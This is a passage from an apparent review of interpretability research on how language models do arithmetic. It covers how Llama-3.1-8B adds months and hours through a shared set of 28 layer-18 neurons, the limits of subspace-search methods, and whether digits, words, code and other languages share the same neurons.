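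The case also offers some reassurance that curves can be usefully divided into features. Ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, reconstructed the curve closely. Dictionaries of different sizes gave features with similar ranges, though some features split by line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports comparable features in open models, but warns that automatic labels often miss the features' role in counting.

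### A shared code without a shared adder

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues separates a code for numbers from the computation that uses it. They trained GPT-2-small from random starting weights to add numbers, and it reached only 54% accuracy on new sums. They then repeated the training with fixed number embeddings from a model pretrained on ordinary text, again starting all the other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs.

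The new network had the same code as the text-trained model, and the code clearly helped. But none of its MLPs or attention layers came from that model, so it can't have inherited any adding neurons and had to learn its own way of adding.

Even word embeddings, which are only a table of vectors and can't perform addition, contain part of the periodic code. Fu and colleagues trained a set with word2vec, a method that predates transformers, and a probe for last digits scored 29, well above chance.

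The same could be true of two tasks inside one model, so evidence for a shared adder has to come from interventions that carry over between tasks. Feucht and colleagues report that in Llama, intervening on directions found using only addition problems also changes the model's answers to questions about months and hours.

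## How does a model work out the month six months after August?

Feucht and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Earlier research had made it seem more likely that models find the answer by going halfway round a circle of twelve months.

### Successor heads and calendar circles

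In 2023, Gould and colleagues described successor heads, which are attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence. The same heads do this for numbers, weekdays and months. The researchers also found features shared by tokens whose numbers end in the same digit. One appears in "2", "32" and "172", and in "second", "twelve" and "February".

To continue a sequence, a model must also recognise that there is one. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for all the parts of GPT-2 Small that contribute to continuing sequences. In one of their texts, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the model had to supply Madison's birth month. Other texts used numerals or number words. The same four attention heads mattered for all three kinds of sequence. Removing one of them, which attends to the latest item, reduced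 the model's preference for the right continuation by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Removing the MLP in layer 9 reduced that preference by more than 90% in each case.

These sequences advance by only one step, so they don't show how a model would add six. Joshua Engels and colleagues tested longer steps in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right and Mistral 7B got 125. Both did worse on weekday questions, where Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31.

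In both models, the vectors on the token for the starting month or day formed a circle. The researchers moved a vector's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole vector, so the models read the starting day or month from the circle.

It was then natural to guess that the model uses a twelve-month version of the Clock algorithm. Each month takes up 30° of the circle, so August is at 240°. Adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of February. But Engels and colleagues intervened only on the token for the starting month or day. Their interventions lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the month or day to the last token. The experiments therefore show where the model gets the starting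 month, but not how it adds six.

### Mistakes that a clock would not explain

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock. Each question involved stepping forwards by up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. For comparison, they also used plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

They numbered the months from January = 1, the weekdays from Monday = 1 and the hours from 0, then added the step to the starting number to get a total for each question. "Three months after June" has a total of 9, and "three months after November" has 14. The table shows how often the model was right for each number of cycles the total spans.

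| Task | Within one cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

The model's accuracy falls once the month's number plus the step exceeds 12. This suggests that the model doesn't treat the months purely as a circle, since passing December would then be no harder than passing June. The evidence isn't conclusive, because questions about long steps, such as 20 months, are probably also rarer in the training text. The model did even worse on prompts that stated the problem as explicit modular arithmetic, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?"

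### Searching for the step that adds

To locate the addition, the researchers first copied whole residual stream vectors at the last token from one question to another. When they copied the vector from "two days after Monday" to "five days after Thursday" at layer 15, the model answered Saturday in 81% of cases. Saturday is two days after Thursday, so the last token had received the size of the step by that layer but not the starting day. From about layer 18, copying the vector transferred the complete answer.

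A whole vector contains many kinds of information. To separate them, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream, that contains one chosen quantity. For a calendar question, the quantities are the starting point, the step and the answer. For example, a researcher could copy one of these quantities from "three months after January" while the model is working on "one month after July".

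| Quantity copied | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Starting month | February, one month after January |
| Step | October, three months after July |
| Answer | April, the answer to the other question |

If h is the vector from the current question, h′ is the vector from the other question, and the columns of the matrix R are the chosen directions, the copying step is

new vector = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

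This replaces only the part of h that lies in the subspace. Over many pairs of questions, the search adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's output and the expected answer. The model's weights stay fixed.

Feucht and colleagues searched for a separate subspace for each task and quantity at every layer. They used 3,584 pairs of questions to adjust each subspace and 512 other pairs to test it. The model answers all of these questions correctly. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and subspaces of eight dimensions worked best for months and weekdays, while subspaces of 14 to 16 worked best for hours and sums. The next table gives the share of test pairs that produced the expected answer at layer 18.

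| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Step, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP at layer 18, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. The researchers conclude that this MLP combines the starting point with the step, because the two are separate just before it and the answer is available just after it. The evidence is weaker for plain sums, where the search could not cleanly separate the two numbers before the MLP. The researchers describe the numbers as more "fused", and the model may already have begun to combine them in earlier layers.

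The calendar circle for the starting month or day was present on that word's token throughout the network. At the last token, a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer first became available. This is consistent with a model that adds without the circle and later converts the result back to a month. But the probe searched only the five directions along which the vectors vary most, so it could have missed a fainter circle.

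### Moving a total between a sum and a calendar question

The model could handle calendar questions and sums differently at layer 18 even if both depend on that layer. A more demanding test is to copy the result of one into the other. The researchers combined the answer subspaces for sums and months, then copied the part of the vector in that combined subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model normally represents the answer to a month question as a total, it should convert the 14 to February, whatever the original question was.

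At layer 18, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, copying from sums also gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Months are the clearest case because the answer is a word. The answer to an hours question is a number, so the model can sometimes output the copied total without converting it.

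Copying in the other direction reveals the total that the model computes for a calendar question. When the researchers copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, which is 8 (for August) plus 6. Across all month questions, it gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

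This experiment gives the best evidence against a twelve-month clock. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they would end at the same point on a clock. But copying from questions with these totals made the model output 3 in one case and 15 in the other. At layer 18, then, the model still distinguishes the two totals, even though the right answer is the same for both.

The method also shows that many mistakes arise when the model converts the total to a month, after adding correctly. For example, the model fails to answer that June is twenty months after October, but copying from this question into a sum can still produce the correct total, 10 + 20 = 30. Among month questions the model answered wrongly, 63% of such interventions recovered the correct total.

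### Why 114 appears alongside 14

Copying from "six months after August" into a sum raises the probability of 114 as well as 14, and for some questions the higher number becomes the most likely answer. The same "+100 echo" occurs with weekdays and hours.

The periodic code for numbers could explain this. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found that the last token represents the total on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Adding 100 to a number moves it a whole number of turns round each circle, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on all six. Any smaller difference changes at least one angle. For example, 64 has the same angle as 14 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 50, but it is on the opposite side of the circles with periods 20 and 100. If the copied information consists mainly of these angles, it can distinguish 14 from 64 but not from 114.

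The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place in calendar questions because the totals are small, reaching only 36 in the month questions. This complements the explanation from the angles, that the circles don't determine the hundreds digit and nothing else in a calendar question does. In an ordinary sum, something other than these circles must determine it, possibly the line for size that Kantamneni and Tegmark include in their helix.

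### Twenty-eight neurons

The next step was to find the individual neurons that write the total at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues gave each neuron in the MLP a score for each task:

score = length of the value vector's part inside the answer subspace / length of the whole value vector

They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye. For a subspace with 16 directions out of 4,096, a random vector would score only about 0.06 (the square root of 16/4,096), so neurons above the threshold are very unusual.

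For plain sums, 28 neurons passed, or about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. For the other tasks, 26 passed for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron, which the researchers left out. Although every months neuron is also a sums neuron, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets is 16/28, or 57%. That is close to the average of 54% that Nikankin and colleagues found between arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B. A moderate overlap can therefore occur even when one task uses only neurons that the other also uses.

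This nesting is related to the earlier results, because the answer subspaces for the four tasks overlap far more than random subspaces would, so the same neurons are likely to score highly in all of them. Switching neurons off is a better test of whether they matter. The table gives the model's accuracy with steps of up to one cycle for the calendar tasks.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 neurons off | All other neurons in this MLP off |
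|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The last column shows that not every large change to this MLP ruins the answer, since switching off more than 99% of its neurons reduces accuracy much less than switching off the 28. This doesn't mean that the 28 neurons can add by themselves, because the other 31 layers were still working in every case. Other parts of the model must also be able to compensate to some extent, because it still got half of the hours questions right without the 28 neurons.

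With only the 28 neurons active in that MLP, most of the additional mistakes in plain sums involved two large numbers. The researchers suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

The researchers also tried other wordings. On questions that began "Today is" and asked what day it would be some number of days later, switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 50.0%. The result was less clear for a question about the time of a flight. The intact model got 39.5% right, compared with 23.0% without the 28 neurons and 20.3% without all the other neurons in the MLP. For that wording, the other neurons seem to matter at least as much as the 28.

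### How the neurons compute 18 + 4

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. As the total increases, a neuron's activation rises and falls with the period of its group, and its value vector lies mainly along the circle with the same period. One neuron in the period-10 group responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". In each case, the last digits of the two numbers are 6 and 7.

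For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' contributions on four of the circles. Each neuron's contribution is an arrow, and the arrows for one period together point approximately towards the angle for 22.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the total | Totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
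| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

Together these circles leave 2, 22, 42, 62 and so on as possible totals. On the circle with period 50, the angles of 18 and 4 add up to 158.4°, which is the angle of 22 and far from the angles of 2, 42 and 62. The groups work in parallel, and none of them has to carry a digit.

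Llama's neurons can do the multiplication that adding angles requires, because each neuron multiplies two sums of inputs. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the step. In one neuron with period 5, one sum responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

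Products of this kind could supply the terms of the Clock formula, such as cos x · cos y, and so perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The match is weaker for plain sums, where both inputs to every neuron depend on both numbers.

Neurons with short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring totals. For example, of two neurons with period 2, one responds when the total is odd and the other when it is even, and they push the residual stream in opposite directions. When the researchers switched off just these two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, whose totals have the opposite parity.

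### From the total to a month or weekday

The study doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February. The base-10 circles don't make this easy, because 14 shares its last digit with 4 (April), not 2 (February). The model may have learned the right month for each total separately, which would fit its increasing difficulty with larger totals. If so, handling the twelve-month cycle would be closer to recall than to calculation.

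It is also unclear which number the model assigns to each weekday. If Monday is 1, copying from a weekday question into a sum produces a total that is 4 too high. Feucht and colleagues therefore treated Monday as 5 when they copied totals between sums and weekday questions. But when they steered the model's internal total, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2.

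They acknowledge that this is "messy" and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They chose each numbering after seeing which one fitted, so the weekday results are weaker evidence for a particular total than the month results. They are confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays because they tested this by switching the neurons off, which doesn't depend on any numbering.

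### Can a learned subspace create the effect it finds?

Much of the evidence for layer 18 comes from distributed alignment search, which selects whatever directions produce the expected answer when the researcher copies them. The model may normally use those directions, but a general worry about the method is that copying them may instead force the answer in a way the model never uses itself.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but no later part of the model responds to it. The second could change the output but is normally 0. The vector is (2, 0) for one prompt and (0, 0) for the other.

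If the search chooses the diagonal between the two coordinates, copying along it changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). This sets the second coordinate to 1, although it was 0 in both original runs, and changes the output. The researcher might conclude that the model stores the relevant information along the diagonal, even though the intervention has activated a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the MLP activations of a model that had to work out who receives something in a sentence. Other researchers have disputed this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream, where Feucht and colleagues searched, are less prone to the problem.

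Searches in the residual stream can still exaggerate an effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) questions whether a successful search is sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm. It notes that even a linear search sometimes scores higher than the model's accuracy, perhaps because the search has partly learned the task.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare copying a learned subspace with copying the whole vector, which involves no learning. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole vector moves the answer by 10 units and one part moves it by 30, the rest must push it back by about 20. A search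 that rewards larger effects will tend to select parts that move the answer further than the whole vector does.

With the cross-entropy objective that Feucht and colleagues also used, the learned effect was larger than the effect of copying the whole vector at most places inside the networks. At some of these places, copying the whole vector had no significant effect. A successful search at layer 18 would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

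Several of the Llama experiments reduce this concern:

- **Copying whole vectors.** This showed that the answer is available at the last token from about layer 18, without any learned subspace. It could not isolate the starting month there, because the step had already arrived. The claim that the two are separate just before the MLP therefore depends on the search.
- **Copying between tasks.** The search for months rewarded only the names of months, and the search for sums rewarded only the results of sums. Neither rewarded the model for answering 14 after copying from a month question or February after copying from a sum. An artefact of one search would be unlikely to produce the right total in the other task.
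- **Steering with probes.** The researchers trained the probes for the circles to predict totals from the activations in plain sums. This training did not reward a change in the model's answer, but steering with the probes still changed the answers to calendar questions in the predicted direction.
- **Switching off neurons.** The learned subspaces helped to select the 28 neurons, but the loss of accuracy came from silencing those neurons, not from copying activations along a learned direction.

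The steering evidence has weaknesses too. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that these features don't fully determine the answer. The results also varied by question. Steering worked for most target totals on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the same researchers, describes their account as "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

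The best support for a shared adder thus comes from copying totals between tasks and switching off the neurons. A further check would be to compare the strength of each learned intervention at layer 18 with that of copying the whole vector, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

### Other questions and other models

Feucht and colleagues tested only calendar questions whose answer was a later time. They did not test questions that require subtraction, such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there between July and September?" The 28 neurons might not contribute to subtraction in the same way.

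The researchers also studied only Llama-3.1-8B and caution against assuming that other models use the same mechanism. Some other models have similar number codes. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Changing a digit on its circle often changed the number the model used. A model could have these circles and still handle months differently.

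Calendar circles also occur in several models, but they may not represent time continuously. Engels and colleagues had found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a weekday moved its position in Mistral 7B towards the previous or the next day, which suggested that the circle was continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

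Researchers moved the activation for a weekday round the circle at a constant speed in an early layer of Llama. The model's output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

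Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. This is consistent with a model that uses each weekday as a label and looks up its number, but also with a clock, because adding whole days requires only seven positions. To test whether Mistral 7B uses a clock, researchers could copy activations from month questions with totals of 3 and 15 into plain sums, as Feucht and colleagues did in Llama. If both produced the same number, that would suggest a clock.

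## Do digits, words, code and other languages use the same neurons?

Llama-3.1-8B appears to use the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months. A related question is whether a model uses the same neurons when the same calculation is written in different forms. For example, the sum of 47 and 36 can appear as "47+36=", as "forty-seven plus thirty-six equals", in a story about buying apples, or in a line of Python.

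Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In July, Naganna and colleagues reported that symbols, word problems and Python share a small set of neurons. In September, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues published figures implying that the most important neurons for sums in digits are mostly different from those for sums in number words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*).

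Stolfo and colleagues made a smaller comparison in 2023. In one late MLP of GPT-J, they ranked the 4,096 output dimensions by their effect on the model's answer and kept the top 400 for each task. The lists for sums in digits and sums in number words had half their dimensions in common. Each shared only 22% or 23% with the list for repeating a number from the prompt, and random lists would share 9.8% on average. This suggests some sharing that is specific to arithmetic, but the tasks only used numbers up to 20, and each output dimension combines contributions from many neurons.

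### Understanding the problem and doing the sum

To solve a word problem, a model must work out which operation to use before it can calculate. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in Llama-3 8B, using short problems like one where a person has 5 things and buys 3 more. At the last token, information about the operation appears in layers 13 and 14, and information about the two numbers in layers 15 and 16. The MLP in layer 18 then has the largest effect on the result. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 addition neurons in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

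To check this order, Cheng and colleagues copied one layer's output at a time from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. Copying from layer 13 or 14 made the answer 18 more likely, as expected if the model applies the copied addition to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7). From layer 15 onwards, 18 became less likely again and 8, the answer to 5 + 3, replaced it. By layer 18, copying transferred that answer almost completely.

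They also copied from problems with letters instead of numbers. Copying from a problem whose answer is x − y into one that requires 5 + 3 made the model favour 2 over 8. The effect was nearly the same when the two problems told unrelated stories. So the model seems to represent "subtract" in a form that doesn't depend on the wording or the numbers, and later layers apply it to whatever numbers are present.

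The models' test results also differ between the two skills. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, models that had to answer without written working were better at writing the right expression than at calculating its value. When Cheng and colleagues let four models write out their working, accuracy rose by an average of 58.7 percentage points at calculation, but only 6.7 at writing the expression with letters. A wrong answer to a word problem may therefore come from a calculation error rather than a misunderstanding.

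Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how the numbers reach the last token in Llama-3-8B. They removed as much communication between tokens as they could. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that position, so the vector held no information about the other numbers. Information from the other tokens could then reach the last token only in layers 15 and 16, and the rest of the calculation had to happen at the last token.

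On sums of three numbers, this stripped-down model still correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model gets right. It needed only five of the 64 attention heads in the two transfer layers to reach 95.5% accuracy. The same restrictions had very different effects on other ways of asking for A + B and A − B.

| Form of the problem | Addition: right answers kept | Subtraction: right answers kept |
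|---|---|---|
| "The sum of … and … is" and its counterpart | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction ("If you add …") | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model solves more than 99% of the word problems and Python programs, so the restrictions must have removed something they need. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the missing parts handle the meaning of the story or code. For example, in "a = 47; b = 36; print(a + b)", the model has to connect each letter with its value, which probably requires earlier tokens to exchange information. The different forms could still use the same MLP neurons for addition once both numbers have reached the last token, even if they need different processing in the early layers.

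### Neurons shared by symbols, word problems and Python

Naganna and colleagues tested this possibility in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each format and each of the four operations, they collected 200 problems that the model solves, all with single-token answers. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could recover more than half of the answers from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. The researchers therefore looked for important neurons at the last token from layer 16 onwards.

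The researchers ranked neurons separately for each of the three formats. They used a quick gradient-based estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then patched each one individually to measure its effect on the answer. They then looked for neurons near the top of all three rankings.

The three-way Jaccard overlap was highest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists got longer. The paper takes this as evidence that a compact core serves every format and that less important neurons are more specific to one. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared set chosen for labeling had 784 neurons, an average of 49 in each of the 16 layers. Chance can't explain this much overlap, since three random lists of 100 from a layer of 14,336 neurons would have only about 0.005 neurons in common on average. But the study had no comparison task in which the model outputs a number without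 calculating, so some of the shared neurons may have more to do with writing numbers than with arithmetic.

Two further tests measured what the shared neurons contribute:

- **Keep-only.** The researchers replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with averages. For addition and subtraction, the score of the right answer came close to its normal level with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, which is at most 3.5% of the neurons there. For multiplication and division, it recovered more gradually.
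- **Knockout.** They replaced only the shared neurons' activations with averages. The score of the right answer fell quickly, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

The keep-only test left all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so it shows only that the shared neurons can replace the full late MLPs. The knockout test used random neurons for comparison, which is a weak baseline because most neurons contribute little to any given sum. A stricter baseline would have been neurons that rank highly in one format but not in the others.

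A shared neuron could still do different things in different formats. To check this, Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' test to label the shared neurons separately in each format. They then grouped the labels into families such as "range of the result" or "digit pattern in one of the numbers". In Llama-3-8B, the three-way Jaccard overlap between a neuron's families across formats averaged 0.64 over the four operations, but only 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same families in every format.

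These two figures are compatible because a neuron can belong to several families. Suppose a neuron belongs to "range of the result" and "digit pattern of the result" in symbols and word problems, and to those two plus a third in Python. Its overlap is 2/3, or 0.67, but it doesn't count as an exact match.

The agreement exceeds chance by more for some operations than for others. For addition, 53.9% of neurons matched exactly, compared with 5.2% with randomly shuffled labels. For multiplication, the average overlap between two formats was 0.76, but shuffled labels already gave 0.57 because some families are so common. The families are also broad, so a neuron that responds to totals from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 700 to 800 in Python would have the family "range of the result" in both.

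### Copying activations from a solved problem to a failed one

Models often solve a calculation in one format and get it wrong in another. Llama-3-8B gets 96.9% of multiplications right in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons when it fails, or the same neurons with the wrong activations.

The researchers looked for pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in Python or a word problem but not in symbols. They then reran the failed prompt, replacing the shared neurons' activations at the last token with those from the solved prompt. Replacing the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% of failures when the activations came from word problems, but results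 were less consistent with activations from Python. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. A simpler explanation for the corrections, however, is that the copied activations already contain the finished answer. The patch covers every layer from 16 to the last, including all those after the calculation. Cheng and colleagues found that copying layer 18's output transfers the answer from one problem to another. They copied the whole vector rather than selected neurons, but the neurons in the new study are also well suited to carrying an answer. For addition in symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels on the shared neurons describe the result, and the rest describe the numbers being added.

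Copying activations from a solved prompt with different numbers (a mismatched donor) could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the model fails on "47+36=" and the researcher copies in activations from a word problem whose answer is 20 + 15 = 35. If the model now answers 35, the patch transferred a finished answer. If it answers 83, the patch restored some general state that lets the model add 47 and 36 correctly.

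Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched donors in their methods, but they discuss results only for matched donors and random neurons. Even a low rate of correction with mismatched donors would be inconclusive unless the researchers also counted how often the model gave the donor's answer. Alternatively, they could copy only layers 16 and 17, which come before the calculation.

If the patch does transfer finished answers, we learn little from its success about why the model failed. That success would also be less surprising than it seems, because a neuron's value vector is fixed and the answer 83 is the same token in all three formats. Feucht and colleagues' test with months was more demanding because the model had to convert the copied total into a different answer.

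Some failures across formats may also occur because a model has the right information but doesn't use it in its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although they compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. Yet a probe on their activations could identify the larger number with more than 90% accuracy, so the models apparently had the information. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the sizes of numbers in one notation did much worse on the other, so the two notations only partly share a representation of size.

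### Sums written out in English, Spanish and Italian

De Varda and colleagues compared arithmetic problems written in digits with the same problems written in words. They tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions with two or three terms. Each problem appeared in digits and in words in three languages, for example as "44 + 22 =" and "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a". Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

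To find the important neurons, the researchers paired each problem with a version with plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last token contributes to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. They used the model's own answers, including wrong ones, to find the neurons it actually uses. For each format, they kept the top 1% of neurons across all layers.

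| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with digits | Share of each set in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

For sets of equal size, the share in the last column is 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap. About a quarter of the neurons for digits are therefore also used for English words. Two random sets of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005 and share 1% of their neurons.

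Even unrelated tasks share more neurons than expected by chance, so chance is a low baseline. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The average overlap was 0.129 for tasks in the same broad domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and 0.030 for tasks in different domains. By these figures, digits and English words overlap about as much as related tasks usually do, and Italian falls between related and unrelated tasks. The comparison is rough because the study kept the top 0.1% of neurons rather than 1% and used only problems that the models solve. The study also reports that arithmetic in symbols and in words uses the same neurons.

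Models with more overlap between digits and English words tended to do better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian result was not statistically significant. There were only 13 models, of very different sizes, and general ability could explain the pattern if more capable models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

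Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons they had selected using digits. Totals tended to be higher for problems the model solved, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. The model almost always failed when the total was low, and sometimes failed even when it was high.

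The researchers confirmed this by patching activations directly instead of estimating the effect. They ran the model on the version with plus and minus swapped and restored the digit neurons' activations from the original problem. The more this moved the model back towards its original answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. This relationship held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, was significant in 32, and was much weaker for random neurons.

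Llama-3.1-8B's use of the digit neurons was a modest predictor of whether it solved a problem. It accounted for 11.0% of the variation in success on English problems, about as much as the model's uncertainty about the next token (11.9%). On Spanish problems, it accounted for 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for uncertainty.

### Why the overlap looks large in one study and small in the other

The results for individual problems partly reconcile the two studies. When a model correctly solves a sum written in words, it tends to use the neurons that matter for digits. The low overlap is an average over many problems, most of which the typical model gets wrong. The studies also differ in several other ways.

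| | Naganna and colleagues | De Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | symbols, word problems and Python | digits and number words in three languages |
| Problems | only those the model solves | solved and failed |
| Layers | 16 onwards in Llama-3-8B | all |
| Neurons kept per format | 50 to 100 per layer at the peak | top 1% overall |
| Ranking | gradients, then patching | gradients only |
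| Answer | one token, the same in every format | may take several tokens and differ between formats |

How a study treats failed problems probably matters a great deal. De Varda and colleagues examined this in Llama-3.1-8B using samples in which the model solved exactly 80% of the problems in each format. The neurons selected in any one format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Neurons selected using only failed digit problems were almost useless for predicting success on problems written in words. The researchers consider the results consistent with a single arithmetic circuit that each format uses to a different degree. But they measured prediction, not overlap, so it remains unclear how much the overlap would rise if they counted only solved problems.

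The results also depend on which layers are examined. A model may need different neurons to recognise "+" and "más", and the sets that de Varda and colleagues compared can include these neurons. Naganna and colleagues started at layer 16, by which point Llama-3-8B has probably identified the operation.

Neurons in late layers help choose the output token. In all three of Naganna and colleagues' formats, that token is the same for a given sum, so any neuron that promotes it directly is likely to appear in all three rankings. After a solved example in Spanish words, the model should begin its answer with a word such as "sesenta", which different neurons may promote. Naganna and colleagues' design may therefore overstate how much of the calculation is shared, while a design with answers in Spanish words may understate it.

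The size of the sets also tends to lower the overlap. The top 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons is about 4,600, or an average of 143 per layer, which is beyond the range in which Naganna and colleagues found the most overlap. Errors in the gradient estimates could lower the overlap further.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide a third comparison of digits and number words. In five models, they selected the most important 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLPs for each of ten tasks. They then ran the model on one task with only another task's connections intact, and replaced the activations in all other connections with those from a different problem. A score of 1 means the preference for the right answer is as strong as in the intact model, and 0 means it is no stronger than with the activations from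 the other problem.

The table shows how well Llama-3.1-8B did on sums in number words with each set of connections.

| Connections selected for | Score on sums in number words |
|---|---|
| Sums in number words | 0.51 |
| Sums in digits | 0.48 |
| Spelling out an expression without calculating it | 0.42 |
| Choosing a verb that agrees with its subject | 0.25 |

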